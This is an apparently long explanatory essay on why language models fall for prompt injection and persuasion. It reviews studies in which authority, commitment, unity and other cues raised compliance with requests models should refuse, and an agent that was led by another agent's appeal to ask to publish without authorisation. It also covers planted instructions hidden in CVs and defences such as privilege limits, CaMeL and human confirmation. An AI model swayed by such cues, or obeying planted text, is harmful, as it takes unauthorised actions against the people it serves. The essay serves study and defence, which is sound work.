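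Whether a model had this gap depended on its post-training. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 had the same gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same base model, had no gap that the study could detect. The gap narrowed when models reasoned about the stakes first, much as this reasoning helped against injections.

The comparison with people fails in several ways. A weak-willed smoker wants the cigarette, and the administrator in the dilemma wants to keep their job, but the recruitment tool has no comparable motive for approving a stranger's application. Its recognition of the attack more likely competes with a trained habit of doing what text tells it to do. The failure also looks more like absent-mindedness than weakness of will, because a reminder after each tool result stopped almost every attack on Qwen3.5-27B, whereas a smoker who lights up against her better judgement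 rarely stops when someone reminds her that smoking is bad for her.

The runs in which Qwen3-8B stated the rule and then broke it seem closer to the human case. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* quotes the philosopher Richard Holton as saying that weak-willed people typically "fail to act on their intentions", and these runs fit that view. But the researchers' software wrote the model's resolution to ignore the side task, so it is unclear whether the model ever had that intention.

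Language models may also be less unified than human minds. We tend to assume that people can draw on whatever sense they have of their own errors when they judge their reasoning. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses them. In a language model these can differ, so a probe might find a warning that neither the written reasoning nor the action reflects. However, some philosophers explain human weakness of will by dividing the mind into partly independent systems, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Donald Davidson. On that account the model is more like us, but it is also harder to say that "the model" knew.

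Agolli concludes that if developers reward a system whenever its assessments and conclusions agree, it can earn the reward by making either one worse. Similarly, a recruitment tool rewarded for matching its actions to its reasoning could learn either to reject the hidden line or to stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

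## Why persuasive wording changes what models agree to do

Persuasive wording can change a model's response even when the model correctly identifies who wrote the message, unlike prompt injections that succeed because the model confuses the source of the text. Suppose a recruitment tool refuses a recruiter's request, then agrees when the recruiter repeats it and mentions being head of the legal department. Both messages come from the user, so the tool's answer changed because of how it treats the job title.

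Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have measured such effects in two large studies. They worked with Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University known for seven principles of persuasion. People comply more readily when an expert stands behind a request (authority), when they have already agreed to something similar (commitment), or when the asker praises them (liking) or has done them a favour (reciprocity). They also comply more readily when time is short (scarcity), when others are doing the same (social proof), or when they share an identity with the asker, such as family (unity).

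### The two Wharton studies

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, on two requests it should refuse. For each request and each principle, they wrote one prompt that contained the cue and a matched control of similar length, tone and context that left the cue out or neutralised it. For the recruiter's message, a matched control might be the same message from someone who mentions being a trainee in the legal department, so that any difference in compliance comes from the sender's rank and not from the extra sentence.

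The researchers ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times, and another model judged whether each reply complied. Compliance averaged 33.3 per cent with the control prompts and 72.0 per cent with the persuasive ones. Across five further requests and 70,000 conversations, the average rise was smaller, about 28 percentage points.

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. It ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six requests they should refuse, the seven principles and the two kinds of prompt, or 126,000 in total.

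Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no score with three levels. A reply showed no compliance if it refused, partial compliance if it gave some of the substance but left out details needed to use it, and full compliance if it included those details. The main figures reported in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) count compliance "in some capacity", which rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. They therefore treat a change from refusal to a partial answer the same as a change from refusal to a full one.

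The table gives the average compliance rate for each principle, without and with the cue.

| Principle | 2025: control → cue | 2026: control → cue | Rise in 2026, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 18% → 84% | 25% → 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 10% → 100% | 47% → 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 64% → 75% | 19% → 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 49% → 57% | 24% → 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 31% → 81% | 54% → 63% | 9 |
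| Social proof | 46% → 57% | 57% → 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 16% → 50% | 23% → 45% | 22 |

In the 2026 study, compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Individual cases varied much more than the averages. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that a unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request from 6 to 66 per cent.

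### How large the effect is

A rise of 16 points means something different at different starting rates, so it helps to compare odds. If a model complies with probability p, its odds of complying are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio compares the odds with the cue (p₁) and without it (p₀):

OR = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 5.1 in the 2025 study (2.57 ÷ 0.50) and about 1.9 in the 2026 study (1.05 ÷ 0.55). Knowledge at Wharton stated that persuasion more than doubled the odds in the later study, which is slightly too high for the pooled rates.

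The fall from 5.1 to 1.9 may not be due to reasoning alone, because the two studies also used different models, requests, wordings and scoring. A pilot from 2025 suggests that reasoning may not even be the main cause. Meincke and colleagues gave their original prompts to GPT-4o, which is larger than the model they first tested and, like it, does not reason before answering. In 22 of the 49 comparisons, compliance could not rise because the model already complied every time or refused every time. In the rest, compliance rose from 23 to 33 per cent, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

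The choice of requests also makes the effect look bigger than it would be for other requests. For the 2026 study, the researchers deliberately picked requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused. This is a sensible way to detect an influence, since a cue is unlikely to change a decision that always goes the same way. But if the same odds ratio of 1.9 applied to a request that a model grants 1 per cent of the time, compliance would rise only to about 2 per cent.

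The large number of conversations can make the studies seem broader than they are. In 2026 the researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle, so the 126,000 conversations measure the effects of seven pairs very precisely but provide little evidence about other ways of expressing the same principles. None of the 2025 control prompts contained the persuasive cue, yet compliance with one of the two requests ranged from 0.7 per cent under one control wording to 99.9 per cent under another. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also found that rewordings that add no social cue can change whether a model refuses. Meincke and colleagues rightly warn against using their results to rank the principles.

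The scoring is less of a worry. A language model graded the replies, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked a sample of 70 conversations. Random grading errors would make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. A cue could still bias the result if it made replies sound friendlier and the grader counted friendliness as compliance.

### Commitment is a different kind of test

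Commitment had by far the largest effect in both studies, but it does not involve rewording the request. The model first answers an easier, related request, then receives the real one in the same words as the control. Without commitment, the average rise in the 2026 study is about 12 points (from 34 to 46 per cent) instead of 16, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.7, compared with about 5.5 for commitment alone.

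Besides any social obligation it creates, the earlier exchange leaves the model's own reply in the conversation as an example of how the assistant behaves there. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, planted replies changed what models did next even though nobody appealed to consistency, so a tendency to continue the pattern might explain much of the commitment effect. The mere presence of an earlier exchange probably doesn't explain it. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which covers eight models, reports that a neutral exchange beforehand lowered compliance, while earlier replies that seemed to set a precedent could turn a refusal into compliance.

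*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separated the appeal to commitment from the earlier exchange. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had agreed to help prepare a briefing but had no permission to publish it. Another AI agent then proposed publishing it. Both versions of the conversation contained the same agreement, but in only one did the other agent cite it as a reason to publish.

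The model asked to publish in 26 of 60 cases without the appeal and in 58 of 60 with it. In 32 pairs the appeal turned a proper decision into an unauthorised request, and it never did the reverse. The model got the facts of the briefing right in both versions, so the appeal did not work by confusing it about those facts.

This test is better controlled than the Wharton comparison, but it also has a flaw. The appeal replaced a sentence that invited the model to judge the proposal on its merits, and removing that invitation may account for part of the change. With no earlier exchange, the model asked to publish every time, so the agreement, which set conditions on the work, may have restrained it until the appeal.

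Boots also tested authority and found no effect, but that result is uninformative. The model never vouched for an unsupported claim, whether or not the other agent claimed authority, and it always asked to publish without approval, so a claim of authority could not have raised either rate.

### A learned link between cues and agreement

Meincke and colleagues think the likeliest explanation lies in training. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and make exceptions for relatives. A model trained to predict such text learns that agreement is more likely after these cues:

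P(agreement | request, cue) > P(agreement | request)

Post-training could strengthen the link between persuasive wording and agreement, because raters tend to reward polite and cooperative replies. The model could learn to agree more often when certain words appear, without having to work out what the speaker is trying to achieve.

If this is right, cues that commonly precede agreement in human writing should work even when they make no sense for the recipient. Reciprocity fits this prediction, since compliance rose by 7 points even though a chatbot has no use for a favour. Unusual wording should also weaken a cue's effect. Neither Wharton study tested this systematically, although different phrasings of a principle did give different results.

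Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about another result that seems to support a learned link. A model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but a survey of AIs has no effect. A learned link would produce this difference, because human writing contains many appeals to what other people do and very few to what AIs do. But a person might well ignore a survey of AIs too. The result also seems to conflict with the 2025 study, where the social-proof cue for at least one request cited the behaviour of other language models and compliance still rose from 90 to 96 per cent.

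### A human-like response to the social situation

A model might instead infer what the speaker is doing, such as flattering or pressuring it, and respond roughly as a person would. Any wording that conveys the same thing should then have the same effect. The wording should also lose its effect when the model recognizes it as a tactic, because people who notice an attempt to manipulate them usually become harder to persuade.

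In the 2026 study, models sometimes named the persuasion tactic in their written reasoning, and one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects an attempt at persuasion, and that they had to make their cues less obvious for the newer models. The 16-point rise is therefore an average for cues the researchers designed partly to avoid notice, and more obvious attempts might well have failed or backfired.

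To describe a user's praise as an attempt to influence it, a model has to distinguish what the user said from why the user said it. A simple link between praise and agreement cannot explain that. A model that does this seems to have a functional understanding of the tactic, at least in that conversation.

Supporters of the learned-link explanation can reply that human writing also describes many people who see through flattery and refuse. A model could have learned that suspicion follows obvious flattery, just as it learned that agreement follows subtler praise. This reply is weak because it could explain any response that people have written about. Titus's Statistical Hypothesis has the same weakness.

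The written reasoning also doesn't prove that noticing the tactic caused the refusal. A model that was going to refuse anyway may be more likely to write about the user's motives. Researchers could test this by suppressing the internal states that represent flattery and checking whether compliance rises. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they removed Claude's recognition that a scenario was staged, and Claude's behaviour got worse.

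Persuasion still worked even when reasoning models could deliberate, so Meincke and colleagues suggest that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. The result does not establish this, because a model could also be persuaded while reasoning, for example by concluding that an expert probably has a good purpose. Reading the reasoning in the conversations where persuasion succeeded would help to settle which happened.

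### A reasonable update about who is asking

Some cues might change a model's answer because they are evidence. For a borderline request, the right response can depend on who is asking and why. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a cue justifies:

odds(legitimate | cue) = odds(legitimate) × P(cue | legitimate) / P(cue | not legitimate)

Suppose 20 per cent of recruiters with a proper purpose mention a senior job title, and 10 per cent of those with an improper purpose do. The title should double the tool's estimate of the odds that a request is legitimate. But anyone can type a job title. If 40 per cent of people with an improper purpose claim one, the title should halve the odds instead and make the tool more cautious.

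A model that updated in this way would respond to cues about the user's identity or purpose, and hardly at all to praise, favours or deadlines. The Wharton results only partly fit this prediction. Liking and reciprocity had the smallest effects, as predicted, but those effects were not zero. Unity's 22-point effect is harder to explain. People have reason to trust relatives they know, but a model has no relatives, so a claim of kinship gives it almost no information about the user. In some prompts, the cue described a character in an imagined scene, whose trustworthiness had no bearing on the unknown user who would receive the answer.

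Direct tests of whether a user's stated purpose changes a model's response give mixed results. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten models handle computer security requests that could serve either defence or attack. What users said about their purpose made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or the DeepSeek model, but it made GPT-5.6 Terra more permissive and Claude Opus 5.5 more cautious. Opus 5.5's caution would be reasonable if people with something to hide are more likely to volunteer an explanation. But the models had the same information and moved in different directions, so they cannot all be responding to it correctly.

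Each of the three explanations may be true of different cues. A model might treat a job title as evidence, respond to praise out of learned habit, and recognise an artificial deadline as pressure. An average over seven principles cannot show which explanation applies to which cue.

### Results on newer and larger models

The three models in the 2026 study were the smaller, cheaper members of their families. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the same three and six others, some of them much more capable, but with a different technique. Someone using the door-in-the-face technique makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised compliance from 16.7 to 50.0 per cent.

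Jordan used 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about some kind of institution. Models often decline to give such opinions, though doing so could do little harm. Each model received every question ten times directly and ten times after refusing a more extreme version. Two other models scored the replies, and a reply counted as compliant only if both judged it so.

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing a larger request |
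|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. The technique therefore failed on all three models that Cialdini's principles had swayed, and it backfired on Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's susceptibility to one human technique is evidently a poor predictor of its susceptibility to another.

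To find out why, Jordan also had each model refuse a large request on an unrelated topic first. All nine models complied with the smaller request more often after the related refusal than after the unrelated one, so stepping down from a larger request does help. But the effect of having just refused something varied by model. An unrelated refusal raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5. All these models learned from human writing, so their opposite reactions probably come more from differences in post-training than from associations they learned from that writing.

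The backfiring does not seem to come from models recognizing the technique, since none of the 5,400 replies in this condition mentioned a persuasion tactic. The technique is also not a general way around refusals. It was tested on requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, and most of these requests asked for something usable, not just an opinion. Compliance did not rise significantly for any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points.

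### What "parahuman" claims

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning it closely mimics human motivation and behaviour. A parahuman system acts "as if" it felt embarrassment or wanted to fit in, whether or not it does.

The Wharton results support part of this description. Cues that influence people also influenced these models, usually in the same direction. The results do not show that the models respond in the way people do, because neither study put the same requests to human participants. The 2025 paper reports effects about ten times larger than those typical of social science experiments, which is a large difference if the models closely mimic people. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a single compliance rate cannot show whether models comply in a human pattern. Conformity experiments, for example, predict how people's answers should change as social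 pressure increases, not just that pressure has some effect. Jordan's results also count against "parahuman" as a description of language models in general, since the same human technique works on some models and backfires on others.

The researchers also claim that models lack understanding. In their summary of the 2026 study, they write that models mirror human patterns of compliance "despite lacking subjective experience or understanding", and they use the same words on their page about the 2025 study. In the 2025 paper itself, they are more careful and deny only that AI systems have human consciousness and subjective experience.

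Neither experiment tests whether the models lack understanding. The researchers counted how often models complied, and the counts could be the same whether or not a model experiences anything. The counts also don't show whether a model has semantic understanding. The experiments do offer slight evidence of functional understanding, contrary to the researchers' claim, because a model that identifies flattery as a tactic seems to have grasped something about what the user is doing.

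Giving in to persuasion doesn't show a lack of understanding. Meincke and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which nurses followed improper medical orders from a telephone caller who claimed to be a doctor. The nurses understood the orders, and the caller's claim worked only because they knew what a doctor was. Their mistake was to give an unverified title too much weight.

But susceptibility to a job title doesn't prove understanding either, since a crude filter that approves any message containing the word "director" is susceptible too. To test whether its recruitment tool understands a claim of authority or only reacts to the title, a firm could have three recruiters send it messages. The first says she is head of the legal department, the second makes the same claim in quite different words, and the third says she is not head of the legal department but wishes she were. If all three messages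 raise the tool's compliance equally, it is probably responding to the mention of the job. If only the first two do, it has understood the claim and acted on it without checking.

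## What each view recommends for secure systems

Some attacks on a firm's recruitment tool will probably succeed however well the firm tests it, so the firm has to decide what the tool is allowed to do. Security specialists disagree about why models follow planted instructions, but they give much of the same practical advice.

### Three explanations of the weakness

A classic confused deputy is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks it to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Engineers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions whenever it opens a file the user named.

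David C accepts that engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data. He therefore advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging rather than count on preventing them.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare a model with a fast-food worker. A drive-through worker will refuse a customer who orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker considers what the customer said, who the customer is and what the job allows, and stops to reconsider if something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan call this last response an "interruption reflex". In their view, models lack this reflex and process text as tokens, without recognizing the hierarchies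 and intentions that people do.

The claim about tokens is too strong. The role probes showed that open models represent who seems to be speaking, although they rely too much on style. Claude Opus 4.5's internal states also flagged invented search results as an injection. The claim about the reflex fits the evidence better. Qwen3-8B often wrote about a risk without defending against it, and it resisted far more attacks when software made it stop and identify the user's task.

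Schneier and Raghavan call the missing reflex an engineering deficiency, and they blame models' overconfidence on how developers train them. They are less consistent about prompt injection, describing it as unsolvable but also admitting that nobody knows whether a model could be immune while commands and untrusted text share a channel. The admission is easier to defend. When Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that general prevention is known to be impossible, a reader objected that the paper he based this on was about jailbreaks and that other architectures might avoid the problem.

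OpenAI treats prompt injection as social engineering, the security term for deceiving people instead of breaking software. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that attackers could at first succeed just by adding an instruction to a Wikipedia page. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers began writing messages that resemble ordinary office business. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests. Filters usually miss these messages because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that relying on such a model will not always be feasible or cost-effective.

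### Whether injection is like a scam

OpenAI had already compared injection with scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and said that neither is likely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, which education can reduce, while injection exploits a flaw in the architecture of language models, which OpenAI has to fix. It says the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that agents can be excused for falling for scams because people do.

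Injection can be both an architectural flaw and a kind of social engineering. The architecture allows a stranger's text to act as an instruction, and attackers use social engineering to write text that the model will follow. Email's original design had a similar flaw because it let senders put any name on a message, but a forger still needed a story that the recipient would believe. Developers can also train models to resist deception, just as people can be taught to resist it.

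OpenAI partly answers the charge about responsibility by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits refunds with software that does not depend on the worker's judgement. That makes the system's designer responsible for containing the damage. However, OpenAI also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, so users share some of that responsibility. The comparison also understates one risk, because an attack that fools a model may work on every copy of it, while an attack that fools one worker may fail on the next.

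### The recruitment tool under fixed limits

David C asks developers to assume that anyone who can get text into a model can do the worst its tools allow. He therefore recommends putting safeguards in ordinary software, which applies the same rules whatever the model writes.

Suppose the recruitment tool can search the applicant database, send email and approve applications. A line hidden in a candidate's CV could then do as much damage as the candidate could with a login to all three systems. The firm could remove these permissions, give the tool one CV at a time and have the software discard any output other than a number from 0 to 100.

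David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. A candidate may submit an application but not approve one, so the tool may not approve one either while a CV is in its input. If the input contains text from several people, the tool should keep only the privileges they all share. The firm should also clear the input between candidates, or a hidden line in one candidate's CV could lower another's score.

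Taken literally, the rule would also forbid scoring, because it doesn't allow candidates to grade themselves. The firm can keep the scores if it treats them as unverified claims. It might use them to decide which CVs a recruiter reads first, but not to approve or reject anyone.

A recruiter would then confirm each approval. David C's post does not mention confirmation, but the other two views recommend something like it. Schneier and Raghavan would train a drive-through system narrowly on food orders and have it refer everything else to a manager. When a safeguard in ChatGPT detects that the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the transfer.

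Confirmation helps only if the person has enough information and time to judge. A recruiter shown only a button and a score of 96 would have very little information. The screen should show the CV, including any text the candidate has hidden, and the evidence for each requirement. A recruiter who has to confirm hundreds of routine actions a day will probably stop reading them, so the firm should require confirmation only for decisions that matter.

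OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence of how much confirmation can help. It reports tests of agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. When GPT-5.6 Sol received a policy on when to ask the user for approval, its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve, and its overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. But the policy consists of instructions to the model, so an attack that changes what the model does might also stop it from asking for approval. The firm would be safer with software that does not record an approval until a recruiter clicks.

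Logging can reveal attacks that get past the other limits or are still being prepared. David C suggests recording tool use and possibly the model's full input and output. Attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. The recruitment firm might notice an applicant who submits six nearly identical CVs, or repeated calls to an email tool that the firm has removed.

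These limits do not stop the hidden line from raising the candidate's own score. A CV has to influence its score, and permissions cannot let the candidate's work history do so while excluding the hidden line. The firm could pass the model only the text visible on the page, and use ordinary software to look up licence numbers in the nursing register. Even then, an unqualified candidate might sometimes reach the top of a recruiter's reading list, which most firms could tolerate. David C says that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

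### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Agents that send emails or move files need more freedom than a tool that returns a number. For such agents, David C points to two 2025 papers on restricting what untrusted text can affect.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Another model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and checking every action against security rules.

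Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to email an interview time to everyone on a shortlist. The planning model writes the steps before any model opens a CV: find the shortlist, take an address from each CV, look up the time and send the message. An order hidden in a CV to email the salary file has no effect, because no step sends that file. A candidate could still trick the model that reads the CVs into returning the wrong address. But the software records that the address came from a CV, so a rule can let the assistant send an interview time there but nothing confidential.

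This is much closer to a parameterised query than a role tag is, because the developer's software sets the command before the untrusted text arrives. The protection also does not depend on whether the model reading that text understands it or recognises an attack.

The design makes the assistant less useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. CaMeL handles requests such as "do whatever the hiring manager's email asks" badly, because the planning model cannot write the steps without the email's contents. Someone also has to write and maintain the security rules, and overly strict rules would constantly interrupt the user.

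Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the strictest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In another, a model reads each document separately and returns its findings in a restricted format, and a later step combines the findings.

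Separate reading would suit the recruitment tool. The model would fill in a form for each CV with the candidate's years of experience, qualifications and licence number, and ordinary software would rank the forms. A hidden line in one CV could then corrupt that candidate's form but no one else's. However, the tool would miss anything the form had no box for, such as an unusual strength or a reasonable request not to contact the candidate's current employer.

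Schneier and Raghavan describe this trade-off as limiting an agent to two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. CaMeL's results suggest that the trade-off is less severe for tasks whose steps are clear in advance than for a general-purpose assistant.

### Whether more capable models resist better

OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be more resistant to planted instructions, and recent results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan bear on this. The benchmark uses planted instructions that try to make agents take harmful actions. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The figures date from July 2026 and come from Schneier on Security, except the one for Fable 5, which comes from The Decoder.

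| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Capability does not explain this order well. Anthropic states in *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet it resisted attacks at least as well. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model, Sol, was the most resistant on this benchmark. But according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks. Attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent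 against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

The latest models resist prompt injection better, but their developers also trained them to do so. In September, OpenAI reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. These figures come from a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks and are not comparable with the July table, where Sol's figure was 20.0 per cent. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, the success rate fell from 3.77 per cent against Sol to 0.21 per cent against Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so the improvement may not come from greater capability.

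A model that gets better at resisting one kind of manipulation may not get better at resisting another. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark, but that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A recruitment tool built on Mythos 5.1 might therefore ignore more hidden instructions in CVs but be easier for a recruiter to mislead with an invented job title.

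The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time in the July figures, so this formula predicts about 38 per cent after 15 attempts. The reported figure was 20.0 per cent, which suggests that Sol is much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. A firm that uses the model in a way that resembles one of the weak scenarios would face a higher risk than the average.

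A model's vulnerability can also change with its environment. In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Safeguards made a much larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. They cut the attacks' success rate per attempt from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, and to zero across 129 test environments when the model did not reason first, according to VentureBeat. Opus 5 also scored zero across 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to the attacks and systems tested. Human attackers beat OpenAI's trained GPT-5-Mini even though it had a perfect score on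 a fixed set of injections.

### Where to spend the effort

The three views differ most on how much to rely on the model's own resistance to attacks. David C lists training as one way to make attacks harder but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse, and it uses containment for those that succeed. Schneier and Raghavan want fundamental advances in AI science and recommend narrow systems in the meantime.

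A simple estimate shows what each kind of effort can achieve:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × damage per success

Training mainly reduces how often attacks succeed, while containment limits the damage when they do. Suppose 100 candidates a year plant instructions in their CVs. If 3.1 per cent succeed and each success wastes a £200 interview, the firm should expect to lose about £620 a year. If it switches to a model that lets only 0.2 per cent of attacks succeed, but gives that model access to payroll data whose theft would cost £1 million, the expected loss rises to £200,000. The loss could be higher still, because valuable data attracts more attacks and more persistent attackers.

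The firm should therefore limit what the tool can access and do before relying on a better model. A model that resists hidden instructions is still worth having, because those limits cannot stop a line hidden in a CV from raising that CV's score.

### What a team's beliefs lead it to build

A team that thinks of the tool as "only autocomplete" might conclude that text in a CV is harmless because autocomplete merely suggests words, and then connect the tool to the approval system without restricting it. Or it might expect the model to react only to familiar phrases, and block those phrases while attackers reword them. If the team took the label as proof that every model is equally easy to fool, it would have little reason to compare models, although the success rates in the July table range from 2.0 to 43.9 per cent.

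The "autocomplete" label can also lead to good decisions. A team that expects the model to fail may give it few powers and check its work, as David C recommends. These precautions would make the system safer even if the team is wrong about how language models work.

A team that believes the tool "understands, so it will know better" makes different mistakes. It might tell the model to ignore orders in CVs, check that it can explain prompt injection, and then give it access to email and the applicant database. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a warning in the developer's instructions stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks on one model but few of those on another. The team would not know which result to expect without testing its own system. The team might also remove safeguards when a more capable model arrives, even if they had been preventing most of the attacks.

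Experienced web developers can also wrongly assume that injection into a model works like SQL injection and has a similar fix. David C has seen many security professionals do this. He recalls that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them, and that it took a decade of compromised systems to produce better defaults. He fears that firms now adding language models to their products will repeat this history.
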